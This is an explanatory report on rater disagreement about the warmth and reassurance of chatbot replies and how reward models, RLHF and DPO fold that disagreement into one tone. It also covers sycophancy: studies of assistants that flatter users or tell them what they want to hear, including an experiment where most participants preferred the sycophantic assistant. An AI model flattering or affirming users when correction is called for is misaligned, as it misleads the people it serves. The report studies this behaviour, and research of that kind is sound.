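# Rater disagreement about the tone of AI responses and its effect on preference-based training

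## How preference training works, and what a tone threshold is

Developers train chat models, the language models behind products such as ChatGPT, partly on human judgements of which of two replies is better. A *rater*, or annotator, is anyone whose judgement of a reply is used in training or evaluation, whether a paid crowdworker, an expert, or a user who clicks on the answer they prefer. Raters judge a reply's content, but they also react to its *tone*, or how warm, enthusiastic, reassuring or formal it is. They often disagree about tone. One rater may find a sentence friendly while another finds it *cringeworthy*, meaning that it seems overdone, presumptuous or embarrassing. Training usually reduces these judgements to a single score for each reply, and how it does so affects the tone every later user sees.

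OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 2026), the post announcing a new default model for ChatGPT, illustrates the kind of sentence at issue by comparing replies from the old and new models. For the prompt "why can't i find love in san francisco", the reply from the older model, GPT-5.2 Instant, begins with "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." The GPT-5.3 Instant reply instead begins by noting that a lot of people struggle with dating in the city. OpenAI calls the old opening unnecessary and unhelpful, and adds that the older model's tone could feel "cringe" because it came across as overbearing or made unwarranted assumptions about what users intended or felt. The update was one of several that OpenAI has made to ChatGPT's tone.

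The pair would make a poor experiment because the replies differ in much more than the opening line. The old reply has six numbered points and the new one has nine. The new reply also includes a personal detail, an upcoming move to New York, that appears nowhere in the question. Both replies contain reassurance, but they differ in where it appears and whom it concerns. The old reply opens by responding to a feeling the user never mentioned, before giving any information. The new reply opens with a line about people in San Francisco generally. Its reassurance comes near the top, where it says there is usually nothing wrong with people who struggle, and near the end, where it says the trouble is "Not a personal failure."

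The old line can divide readers. Someone who asked the question after another bad date may read it as what a friend would have said first, while someone curious about the city's dating pool is treated as a person who fears being broken. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* describes complaints of the latter kind from Reddit users, who felt "infantilized" when they only wanted information and ChatGPT responded as if they were panicking. Some cancelled their subscriptions. The new model also had critics. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT feel less ‘cringe’ with GPT-5.3 Instant update* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not define "cringe", and reports that some users still missed the intimacy of GPT-4o, an earlier model.

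For TechRadar's *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying* (2026), a journalist who dislikes constant praise from AI interviewed users who like it. One of them, Jade, said that a supportive tone completely changes how she experiences a stressful situation. Such interviews show that the reaction exists, but not how common it is. *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), a feasibility study of a chatbot for managing stress, found the same division among people using one system. Some participants thought its attempts at empathy were helpful, while others thought they were forced or artificial.

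Tone overlaps with *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when the situation calls for correction or reserve, but they are separate properties. A warm reply can still contradict the user, for example. Much of the published evidence mixes the two. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people and chatbot advice on health and relationships, one participant complained that a chatbot "only tells you what you want to hear", while others valued the validation, often because they had no comparable human support. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' discussions of ChatGPT, found serious concern about sycophancy in roughly 9% of the discussions and appreciation of it in others. The people in both studies were reacting to agreement at least as much as to tone, so their views are only indirect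 evidence about tone.

### From preference pairs to a chat model

A chat model starts as a language model trained on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual next steps. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate examples of good replies that people provide. Preference training comes after that. A rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The two replies and the rater's choice form a *preference pair*, and developers collect these in large numbers.

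Raters cannot judge every reply that a model produces during training. Developers therefore fit a second model, the *reward model*, to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number. To connect that number to the choices raters made, developers typically use the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

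Here rA and rB are the scores of replies A and B, and exp is the exponential function. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons out of 100. Only the difference matters, so a score has no meaning on its own. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 0.73.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. For each preference pair, the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. In the case above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training then adjusts the scores to lower the total penalty. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, a score difference of about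 1 fits best. The result is the same whether the other 27 misread the replies, clicked carelessly or have different tastes.

Chen and colleagues trace this to an assumption in the formula, namely that one ranking of the replies holds for everybody, with disagreement treated as noise around it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes the same fact in the language of voting theory. A reward model fitted to the choices of many annotators produces one number per reply, and when the annotators disagree, that number aggregates their preferences whether or not anyone meant to hold a vote. (The nearest familiar voting rule is the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the others.)

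The chat model then writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm alters the chat model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. A common algorithm is *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which limits how much the model can change in one step. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the supervised model, because a reward model's scores become unreliable for replies unlike any that raters saw. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by having the chat model write several replies and sending the user the highest-scoring one.

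*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains the chat model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. DPO measures how much more or less probable each reply has become compared with a frozen copy of the chat model from before this stage, and uses that change in place of the score in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO is simpler to run, but as Chen and colleagues observe, it still relies on Bradley-Terry. It therefore still assumes that all raters share one ranking.

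*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes preference training as a series of design choices: how to elicit judgements, how to aggregate them into a model, how to generalise beyond the data, and how to turn the result into behaviour. Generalisation is necessary because raters compare replies to a limited set of prompts, and the reward model has to score replies to all the others. If raters liked reassurance in replies about bereavement, the reward model may also give a higher score to a reassuring reply about a tax form, even though no rater judged that reply.

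In its post, OpenAI credits user feedback for the new tone of GPT-5.3 Instant but does not trace the "you're not broken" line to any one stage of training. Preference pairs, example replies in supervised fine-tuning, or instructions about how to treat distressed users could have encouraged it.

### What a tone threshold is

The Bradley-Terry formula does not specify why a rater prefers one reply to another. For tone, a simple account is that a rater likes a reply more as a tonal quality, here warmth, increases up to some level, and less as it increases further. That level is the rater's *tone threshold*. Even a rater with a low threshold prefers the warmer of two replies when neither exceeds it.

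Clyde Coombs's ideal point model, which Chen and colleagues apply to training language models, is an older version of this idea from psychology. In the model, each person has an ideal point, the point they would like best in a space of possible options, and prefers whichever of two options is nearer to it. On a single line from cold to warm, the ideal point is the tone threshold. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that such models have long been used in political science and psychometrics to represent differing preferences. They allow two people to rank the same replies in opposite orders without either being mistaken, which a single universal ranking rules out.

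In Coombs's model, distance from a person's ideal counts the same in either direction, so someone whose ideal warmth is 4 would be indifferent between replies at 2 and 6. This may be wrong for tone. Complaints about therapy-speak suggest that too much warmth can annoy people more than an equal lack of it, but these complaints are weak evidence because users who find a reply slightly too dry have little reason to post about it.

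A difference in thresholds is only one way for raters to disagree about a warm reply. They may also differ about how warm the reply seems in the first place, and about what the situation calls for. Imagine three raters who all reject the GPT-5.2 answer about San Francisco:

- Ana finds the opening line very warm, and wants less warmth than that.
- Ben would happily accept more warmth, but to him the line is a stock phrase with no warmth in it.
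- Chloe finds the line warm and generally likes warmth, but thinks that a question about a city calls for facts.

Only Ana's objection comes from her tone threshold. The preference pair records the same choice from Ana, Ben and Chloe, but their objections call for different changes to the model. Making it less warm would satisfy Ana but wouldn't help Ben. Chloe would want it to distinguish questions that invite comfort from those that don't.

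An experiment by Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, shows signs of each kind of difference. They had 234 people describe two problems to a chatbot: a habit they wanted to change and a recent situation that had upset them. One group first saw a panel display a "thinking" statement for five seconds, in which the chatbot claimed to be empathetic and validating. Another group saw a statement about expertise, and a control group saw none. The researchers used the same prompt to generate the advice that followed in every group.

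The emotional statement raised the average warmth rating from 4.01 in the control group to 4.71, on a scale of 1 to 7. Within the group that saw it, the standard deviation was 1.6, more than twice that increase, so people who had seen the same sort of display differed widely in how warm they rated the chatbot. Some of that spread arose because each participant received advice on a different problem and because some people give higher ratings than others.

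In written comments, participants disagreed about how much warmth is welcome. Several felt supported and compared the chatbot to a friend. Others found the idea of a chatbot expressing emotional support "patronizing", "weird" or "inauthentic", and one wanted "simple direct responses, not a pop psych opinion". One participant remarked that the habit problem was not emotional enough to need deep support, but the effect of the display on ratings did not differ reliably between habit problems and upsetting situations. The experiment is also limited as evidence about tone, because the researchers varied a statement shown before the reply and did not vary the tone of the reply itself.

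Thresholds can also vary within one person. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a preference about an assistant's manner as something that depends on the user, the context and the time. Its test of AI assistants uses four simulated users modelled on characters from two television comedies, each with 14 preferences, including tone and emotional engagement. Of the 56 combinations of user and preference, 18 had different settings at work and in private life. Sitcom characters can't show how much real people vary, but the scheme is sensible. The TechRadar interviews include an example of change over time. Luca found a chatbot's cheerleading useful while he was struggling at work, but later he began to wonder whether it was "love bombing" him and turned its personality settings down. It is difficult to know from the outside whether his threshold had fallen or the same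 praise had stopped seeming warm.

### An invented example with three replies

An example with invented numbers makes the idea of a threshold precise. Three replies to the San Francisco question contain the same information and differ only in warmth. The plain reply has a warmth of 1 and goes straight to the facts. The friendly reply has a warmth of 5 and first acknowledges that dating there can be frustrating. The effusive reply has a warmth of 8 and surrounds the facts with praise and reassurance.

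The raters come in three types. Strict raters have a threshold of 3 and make up 20% of the pool. Middling raters have a threshold of 6 and make up 25%. The remaining 55% are tolerant, with a threshold of 9. For a reply of warmth w and a rater with threshold t, the rule for liking is:

- liking = w, if w is at most t
- liking = t − 2(w − t), if w is greater than t

Each point of warmth up to the threshold adds one point of liking, and each point beyond it subtracts two. An effusive response, for instance, is 2 points past the middling threshold of 6, so a middling rater's liking is 6 − 4 = 2. It is 5 points past the strict threshold of 3, so a strict rater's liking is 3 − 10 = −7.

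| Rater type | Share of raters | Threshold | Plain (warmth 1) | Friendly (warmth 5) | Effusive (warmth 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20% | 3 | 1 | −1 | −7 |
| Middling | 25% | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Tolerant | 55% | 9 | 1 | 5 | 8 |

A negative figure means the rater dislikes the reply. Plain gets a 1 from every rater because its warmth is below all of their thresholds. The example assumes that raters perceive the same warmth in a reply and agree about what the question calls for, so they differ only in their thresholds. It also leaves out careless clicks and raters who mark everything low. The double penalty for excess warmth is also a choice, and a milder penalty would make the strict raters' figures for Friendly and Effusive less extreme.

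## Why the same reply seems friendly to one rater and cringeworthy to another

### How often raters disagree

MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets of human preferences, originally included only one combined label for each preference pair, which hid any disagreement among the raters. The original release of HelpSteer2 also left out the pairs with the most disagreement. With help from the datasets' creators, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the individual judgements in *Diverging Preferences* and studied how often and why they conflicted. Most of the prompts are requests that real users typed to a chatbot.

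MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs. Four raters judged each pair, choosing a reply or calling a tie, and marked their preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters instead scored each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues inferred each rater's preference from the gap between the two scores, treating one point as slight and two or more as significant. In both datasets, they counted a pair as having *diverging preferences* if raters favoured different replies, unless every judgement was a tie or a slight preference. Preferences diverged in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

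Zhang and colleagues also calculated a weighted kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. A two-step disagreement on the scale counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which is better than chance but far from consensus. Careless rating and differing tastes both lower kappa, and telling them apart requires having the same person judge the same replies more than once.

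The percentages also depend on how many people judge each pair. In the invented example, strict and middling raters (45% of the pool) prefer the Friendly reply to the Effusive one, and tolerant raters (55%) prefer the Effusive one. Two raters drawn at random from this pool disagree about half the time, but three are not unanimous 74% of the time, and four 87% of the time. The chance that all four agree is 0.45⁴ + 0.55⁴, or about 0.13. The MultiPref figure of 39% therefore applies to panels of four, and it differs from the HelpSteer2 figure partly because the panels and the question were different.

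Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen cases of diverging preferences from each dataset and drew up ten categories for the causes of disagreement. Four concern the style of the reply. *Verbosity* covers how much detail a rater wants, *format* covers lists and headings, and *complexity* covers how much expertise a reply assumes. *Aesthetic taste* mostly concerns creative writing, such as a choice between two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". The other six cover ambiguous requests, errors, and disputes about refusals, safety and what the model can do.

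| Cause of disagreement | Share in MultiPref | Share in HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing against complying | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% |

The four style shares alone add up to 108% for HelpSteer2, because one disagreement can have several causes. Assigning causes is partly a matter of opinion. When three of the researchers independently labelled 50 new cases from each dataset, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6.

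None of the ten categories is for warmth, praise or reassurance, so any sampled disagreements about tone are in the other categories. In one published example, a user asks about designing a video game in which the player overthrows the US government. One reply refuses, and the other opens with "What a fascinating and thought-provoking question!" Zhang and colleagues use the pair to illustrate disagreement over refusing, but a rater could also have rejected the second reply because of the compliment. Reassurance also makes a reply longer, so a rater who is tired of it may just call the reply wordy.

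The figures therefore apply to tone only by analogy. Raters often split over other matters of manner, so they plausibly split often over warmth too, but the figures don't measure how often. The splits are also too common to dismiss as a few stray ratings. Standard reward models treat them that way when they favour one reply in a divided pair almost as firmly as in a pair where raters agree.

### How people react to affirmation, empathy and politeness

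Experiments with chatbots that differ in manner give more direct evidence. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of how people respond to an assistant that affirms them. In the fifth, 500 US adults described a personal situation on which they wanted advice, then had three exchanges with each of three assistants, labelled only Models A, B and C. All three ran on the same version of GPT-4o. The sycophantic one supported the user's views and reasoning, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned what the user said. When asked which assistant they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations reliably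 affected the choice.

People who chose the sycophantic assistant were the most likely to say that it understood them best, and they mentioned ease of conversation more often than people who chose the challenging one. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice. People who chose the neutral assistant gave less distinctive reasons. All three groups were about equally likely to say that their assistant gave the most useful advice. The groups seem to have differed mostly in what they wanted from the conversation.

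Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three assistants identical instructions about tone, so participants' choice among them is evidence of a taste for affirmation and only indirectly of a taste for warmth. But the researchers used a second step to remove validating language from the neutral assistant's replies, and this probably removed some warmth too. A participant who chose that assistant might have liked its balance or just its cooler manner.

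Another of the five studies suggests that what people say they want is a poor guide to these choices. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people how much they would value different kinds of support from either someone close to them or an AI system. Respondents rated emotional support and recognition of their strengths as much less important when they came from an AI. Yet in the study where people chose an assistant, feeling understood was the reason that distinguished those who chose the sycophantic one. The two studies used different participants and questions, so they don't show that anyone contradicted themselves, but a developer who relied on the survey alone would expect less demand for affirmation than people's choices revealed.

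In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) built three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot that differed in empathy. One was told not to respond empathetically, one kept GPT-4o's usual manner, and one responded to cues such as self-criticism as a health professional might. In a pilot with 21 people, split into groups of eight, four and nine, participants generally rated the non-empathetic coach as more enjoyable and satisfying, and the empathetic coach as easier to use. With groups this small, the differences could easily be chance, and the researchers do not treat them as conclusive.

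In the longer study that followed, each participant used all three versions in rotation over six weeks. The non-empathetic coach again came out slightly ahead on several measures, but none of the differences in average ratings was statistically significant. Only 13 of the 33 people who started were left in the analysis. They also had trouble telling the versions apart, and the average rating for how empathetic the coach seemed rose only from 4.62 for the non-empathetic version to 4.96 for the most empathetic one. In the pilot, participants had described all three versions as friendly, and even the coach instructed not to be empathetic could strike someone as empathetic, so part of the disagreement about warm replies is over whether they are warm.

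Before the six-week study, 106 people said what they wanted from such a coach on a scale from 1 (more direct) to 5 (more empathetic). Their answers were spread out and leaned towards directness. (The paper gives a standard deviation of 9.35, which is impossible on a five-point scale, so only this general description is usable.) Of the 13 people in the analysis, four chose 1, two chose 2, five chose 3, two chose 4 and nobody chose 5.

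*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) found sharper reactions when it tested how people take correction from a chatbot. Each of the 158 participants imagined they were about to act against their own good intentions, for example by ordering fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. The chatbot then objected in one of three styles. The direct version told the user what to do, and the polite version suggested an alternative. The third seemed to let its disapproval slip out, with "um" and "hmm", before correcting itself and offering a milder suggestion.

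On average, the polite style provoked the least anger, with a mean of 1.73 on a seven-point scale against 2.45 for the direct style and 2.39 for the slips, and participants found it the most persuasive. In their comments, though, they described the same style in opposite ways. Many found the polite chatbot "considerate" or "supportive", several called it "condescending" or "patronizing", and others were bored. The slips reminded one participant of a sarcastic friend, and another found them "funny and disarming", but a third felt offended and ashamed. GPT-4o wrote a new message for every conversation, so some of these differences may come from the wording. Participants were also role-playing, and real advice about their own dinner may hurt more.

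Reddit discussions show how users react to their own conversations, but nobody controlled what those users saw. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments about ChatGPT from the second half of 2025. One user with a programming question complained that the chatbot praised the question first instead of just answering it. Another, who works in mental health, defended the older GPT-4o for telling people that it took courage to seek support. Both were reacting to praise placed before an answer, but in very different circumstances.

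In that analysis, the researchers estimated that 9.96% of the discussions expressed positive feeling about sycophancy or related behaviour, close to the share that expressed serious concern. The similar shares are little evidence of how users in general divide, because the researchers estimated both by matching words against lists, and people who post about flattery are unlikely to be typical users.

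### What it would take to measure a threshold

None of these studies locates anyone's tone threshold. Ibrahim and colleagues varied agreement, and Cox, Wester and van Berkel compared styles that differ in kind, so neither set of replies forms a scale from less warmth to more. The exercise coach study comes closer because it used three levels of empathy, but users could hardly tell them apart. In answering the survey question about directness and empathy, people described something like an ideal point, but they had not yet tried the coach. A complaint that a reply was "patronizing" shows that it went past that person's limit, but not by how much.

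To measure a rater's threshold properly, a study would show the same rater several replies with the same content and increasing warmth, and record where liking starts to fall. In the invented example, if a rater prefers Friendly (warmth 5) to both Plain (warmth 1) and Effusive (warmth 8), the rule for liking places the threshold between about 3.7 and 7. That range includes people who would find Friendly slightly too warm and people who would have liked it warmer. A typical preference pair provides only one comparison, and comparing Friendly with Effusive shows only whether the threshold is above or below 7. Even these limits assume that excess warmth lowers liking twice as much as missing warmth, which a real study would also have to estimate.

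Raters would also need to report how warm each reply seemed. Otherwise a rater who notices no warmth in the Effusive reply would look the same as one who notices the warmth and enjoys it.

### Why thresholds and reactions differ

#### The task at hand

The best-supported cause is the task, because experimenters can change it while keeping the rest of a conversation fairly constant. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a fictional user, Alice, pointed it out. Participants then chose between two apologies. Each apology was rote (just saying sorry), explanatory (giving the cause of the mistake) or empathic (focusing on its effect on Alice). The correction that followed was the same each time.

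Participants generally preferred the explanatory apology. But when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to Alice and she asked whether it would have told a boy the same, they preferred the empathic one because it acknowledged the emotional impact. When the chatbot had invented an academic reference, there was no clear favourite. Sympathy that suits an insult can therefore seem irrelevant after a factual mistake. However, the study used only one story for each kind of error, so the details of the story may have mattered as much as the kind of error. Participants were also judging apologies addressed to someone else.

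Cox, Wester and van Berkel found a similar but smaller effect. Their direct chatbot was less persuasive about matters that affect society, such as saving water or voting, than about the user's own diet, sleep or money. One participant felt it should not be pushing people to vote.

Other results give less support to the task as an explanation. In the fifth study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants preferred the sycophantic assistant across the personal topics they brought. The experiment with displayed "thinking" statements likewise found no reliable difference between habits and upsetting situations. The task may matter most when the tasks are very different, such as help with a bereavement and help with a spreadsheet, and much less among different kinds of personal problem.

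#### Motive for use and personality

The reasons people give for choosing an assistant suggest that they also bring different purposes to the same task. Two people describing the same quarrel with a partner can hope for different replies if one wants to feel understood and the other wants an objective opinion. On Reddit, the users who valued validation included people dealing with trauma or low self-esteem and people without much support from friends. The evidence that motive affects preference is moderate. It comes from both an experiment and people's own accounts, but participants gave their reasons after choosing, and nobody randomly assigned them a motive.

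The evidence that personality explains these differences is weaker than one might expect. In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that agreeableness, the strength of a person's social network and prior trust in AI advice did not change a sycophantic assistant's main effects on outcomes such as whether people would turn to the AI or to friends for advice. This weakens the idea that only a vulnerable type of person responds to affirmation, but it does not test whether personality predicts how much warmth someone can tolerate. Personal traits may still play some role, since Ashktorab and colleagues report that preferences among apologies varied by user as well as by situation.

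#### Repeated exposure

A phrase that is pleasant at first can become irritating with repetition. The Reddit users who complained about flattery often pointed to replies that began with words like "Perfect" or "Excellent" and ended with offers of further help. One user had learned to skip the compliments and look for where the content started. Praise that follows every question can't be a judgement of any particular question, so users perceive less warmth in it as it recurs.

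The three-week study is the best test of whether people generally tire of affirmation, and it did not find that they do. Of its 1,364 participants, those with an AI system had 12 conversations each. People with the sycophantic assistant felt increasingly understood by it, and this feeling rose faster than it did among people with the neutral one. Measures of mood after each conversation stayed flat or declined slightly. Li, Liang and colleagues also found that, over six weeks, users' intention to follow advice shifted towards the most empathetic coach relative to the non-empathetic one, although this result comes from the same 13 people.

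These results are compatible with the complaints. The experiments measured an assistant's general stance over a few weeks, with topics that varied between sessions, whereas the Reddit users were objecting to particular formulas, in some cases after long use. Neither experiment counted how often a participant met the same phrase. The claim that stock phrases grate is therefore plausible and fits many accounts, but these experiments did not test it. There is decent evidence against the broader claim that people quickly tire of being affirmed. In any case, a rater who judges each preference pair once would have little chance to notice a formula that a regular user sees every day.

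#### Culture, language and neurodivergence

Norms about comfort and praise differ between cultures, and a phrase that is ordinary in one language can sound gushing in another. Culture and language could therefore plausibly affect raters' tone thresholds, but none of the user studies above compared cultures or languages. The experiments that report a location recruited mainly or wholly in the United States. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that the effects they found could be weaker, stronger or reversed where people have different norms about social support.

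The evidence on neurodivergence, a term that covers autism among other differences in how people think and perceive, is similar. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, suggests that designers may build a neurotypical idea of friendliness into their systems. That part of the work studies the people who create chatbots and robots, so it concerns the assumptions behind a tone more than users' reactions to it. In some of the accounts from Reddit, users report that ChatGPT's validation helped them manage autistic meltdowns, so plain answers with no reassurance may not suit every autistic user. A handful of posts can't establish what autistic people in general prefer, but they are reason enough not to assign one threshold to all of them.

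## Choosing raters and the question they are asked

A preference pair records which reply a rater chose but not the circumstances of the choice, which can determine the result when raters judge tone. A developer collecting preferences has to decide who the raters are, whose point of view they take, how much of a conversation they see and what form their answers take.

### Who rates

Developers can hire crowdworkers quickly and give them almost any prompt. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains 169,352 comparisons, but *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that only 115 people made them, an average of nearly 1,500 each. In a group this small, the tastes of the busiest raters carry a lot of weight. In the invented example, Effusive beats Friendly by 55 to 45 if everyone judges the same number of pairs. With the same tastes, Friendly would win by about 54 to 46 if the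 strict raters judged twice as many pairs as everyone else.

The same paper introduces Community Alignment, a dataset with a much wider pool of 3,603 paid raters in the United States, Italy, France, Brazil and India. The median rater made 67 comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same replies. Ten is still a small sample. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, estimate that capturing a representative range of beliefs about one item takes dozens of raters, if not hundreds. They cite a study of toxic language that recruited 641 people but could cover only 15 examples. With a fixed budget, a developer who wants more people to judge each prompt has to use fewer prompts.

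Users can judge replies to questions they really asked. On Chatbot Arena, an open website, visitors compare two replies, usually from different models, and vote for one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people judge replies to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Someone who asked about dating after a bad evening knows whether they wanted comfort, whereas a crowdworker has to guess. But volunteers select themselves, and people who enjoy comparing chatbots may judge tone differently from people who use one to fix a spreadsheet.

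Experts are useful for only some questions about tone. A bereavement counsellor may know that a certain kind of reassurance tends to hurt, but has no special authority on how much warmth other people should enjoy. A person's own experience can matter as much as professional training. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at them. The equivalent for tone would be to ask people who have sought a particular kind of help to judge replies to requests for it.

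### Whose point of view the rater takes

The same person can answer differently depending on whom they answer for. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that crowdworkers for HH-RLHF were told to pick the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. Raters in this role have to imagine the user's state of mind. If they imagine that the person asking about San Francisco is distressed, they may reward "you're not broken", a phrase that rests on the same unwarranted guess and that users who only wanted information found presumptuous.

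Raters who answer as themselves avoid that problem, but the instructions can still affect which situations they bring to the model. *PLURAL* (2026) notes that participants in Community Alignment were told to talk to the model about something that was important to them or represented their values, with suggestions such as family, religion and work. Those conversations are useful for studying differences in taste, but they provide less evidence about how much warmth people want when they ask for help with a tax form.

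Raters can also predict what other people would choose. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) asked three annotators to estimate, for 150 pairs of answers, how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. An annotator who preferred answer A could still say that only two in ten would agree. The paper reports that this gave more reliable results than asking annotators for their own choices. In the invented example, a strict rater with good judgement of other people would estimate that five or six in ten prefer Effusive to Friendly. That estimate contains more information about the pool than the rater's own vote.

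Raters who are asked to predict other people's taste may misjudge how common their own reactions are. Someone who finds praise embarrassing may assume that nearly everyone does. Ibrahim and colleagues found a mismatch between survey answers and actual choices, which is another reason for caution. These predictions therefore need checking against direct choices from a larger group.

### After one reply or a whole conversation

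Judging one reply at a time makes it clear what the rater is reacting to, and it also hides any effect of repetition. If seeing the same effusive opening every day lowered the tolerant raters' threshold from 9 to 6, they would have the same taste as the middling raters, and the whole pool would prefer Friendly to Effusive. But Effusive would still win in a dataset of first impressions. It is uncertain whether thresholds fall like this, since the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues did not find that people generally tired of affirmation.

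A judgement at the end of a conversation can take repetition into account, but it is hard to trace to a particular sentence. PRISM, a dataset from 1,500 raters, generally collected written feedback at that point. One participant complained that the model had not asked questions, because "a conversation is a back and forth". That complaint is about the whole conversation, and no single preference pair would reveal it. In Community Alignment, raters instead chose among four replies at each turn of a conversation lasting two to four turns, and they explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

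In longer conversations, raters' early choices can limit their later ones. In PRISM, raters first saw replies from different models, and the model they preferred then supplied all the replies they compared in later turns. A rater who picked a warm model at the start may have seen only warm replies afterwards, in which case the later ratings cannot reveal a preference between tones, whatever question the rater is asked.

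*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* includes an experiment on this problem, but for social values rather than tone. The researchers took prompts from PRISM and generated replies either independently or with an instruction that made them differ. An *LLM judge*, a language model that scores or compares replies in place of a human rater, then picked the reply closest to a given value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on the independent replies beat the original model only about as often as chance, while those fine-tuned on the varied replies won about 70% to 90% of the time. Developers who want to learn about thresholds probably need to vary warmth deliberately in a similar way.

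### How the format can decide the winner

Raters can pick the better of two replies, and may also be asked how strongly they prefer it. Often they can call a tie. They can also score each reply separately, or say whether its tone is acceptable. In the invented example, three of these formats produce three different winners from the same raters and replies. The calculation assumes that raters call a tone acceptable when its warmth is no higher than their threshold.

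| Question | Plain | Friendly | Effusive | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this tone acceptable? (share saying yes) | 100% | 80% | 55% | Plain |
| How much do you like it? (average) | 1 | 3.8 | 3.5 | Friendly |
| Do you prefer it to Friendly? (share saying yes) | 20% | – | 55% | Effusive |

Effusive also beats Plain by 80 to 20, so it wins both of its head-to-head contests.

Asking whether a tone is acceptable only detects objections. Every rater accepts Plain but none likes it much, so a developer who trained only on this question would push the model towards a flat tone. The wording of the question also matters. Middling raters find Effusive too warm but still like it a little (a liking of 2). If they were asked about the whole reply instead, and accepted any reply with a positive liking, 80% of raters would accept Effusive, the same share as for Friendly.

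A simple comparison gives every rater one vote, however strongly they feel. Tolerant raters like Effusive 3 points more than Friendly, while strict raters like it 6 points less. An average of scores reflects the size of these differences, so Friendly comes out ahead. Each reply's average is found by multiplying each rater type's score by that type's share of the pool, then adding the results. For Effusive, that is 0.20 × (−7) + 0.25 × 2 + 0.55 × 8 = 3.5.

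Friendly leads only if the scale goes low enough. If the lowest score corresponded to a liking of 0, strict raters would give that score to both Friendly and Effusive. The averages would then be 4.0 for Friendly and 4.9 for Effusive, so Effusive would win. Scores also depend on a rater's severity, the habit of marking all replies low. Severity doesn't affect a comparison because it applies equally to both replies.

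*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) directly tests scores against comparisons, because raters gave both for the same replies. They first scored each HelpSteer2 reply on five-point scales, one for helpfulness and four for other qualities. They then chose between the two replies in each pair and said whether their choice was slightly better, better or much better. The two formats mostly agreed: preferences and differences in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90. But when two replies had equal helpfulness scores, raters still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Coarse scores can therefore miss small differences that a comparison reveals, which may often include differences in tone.

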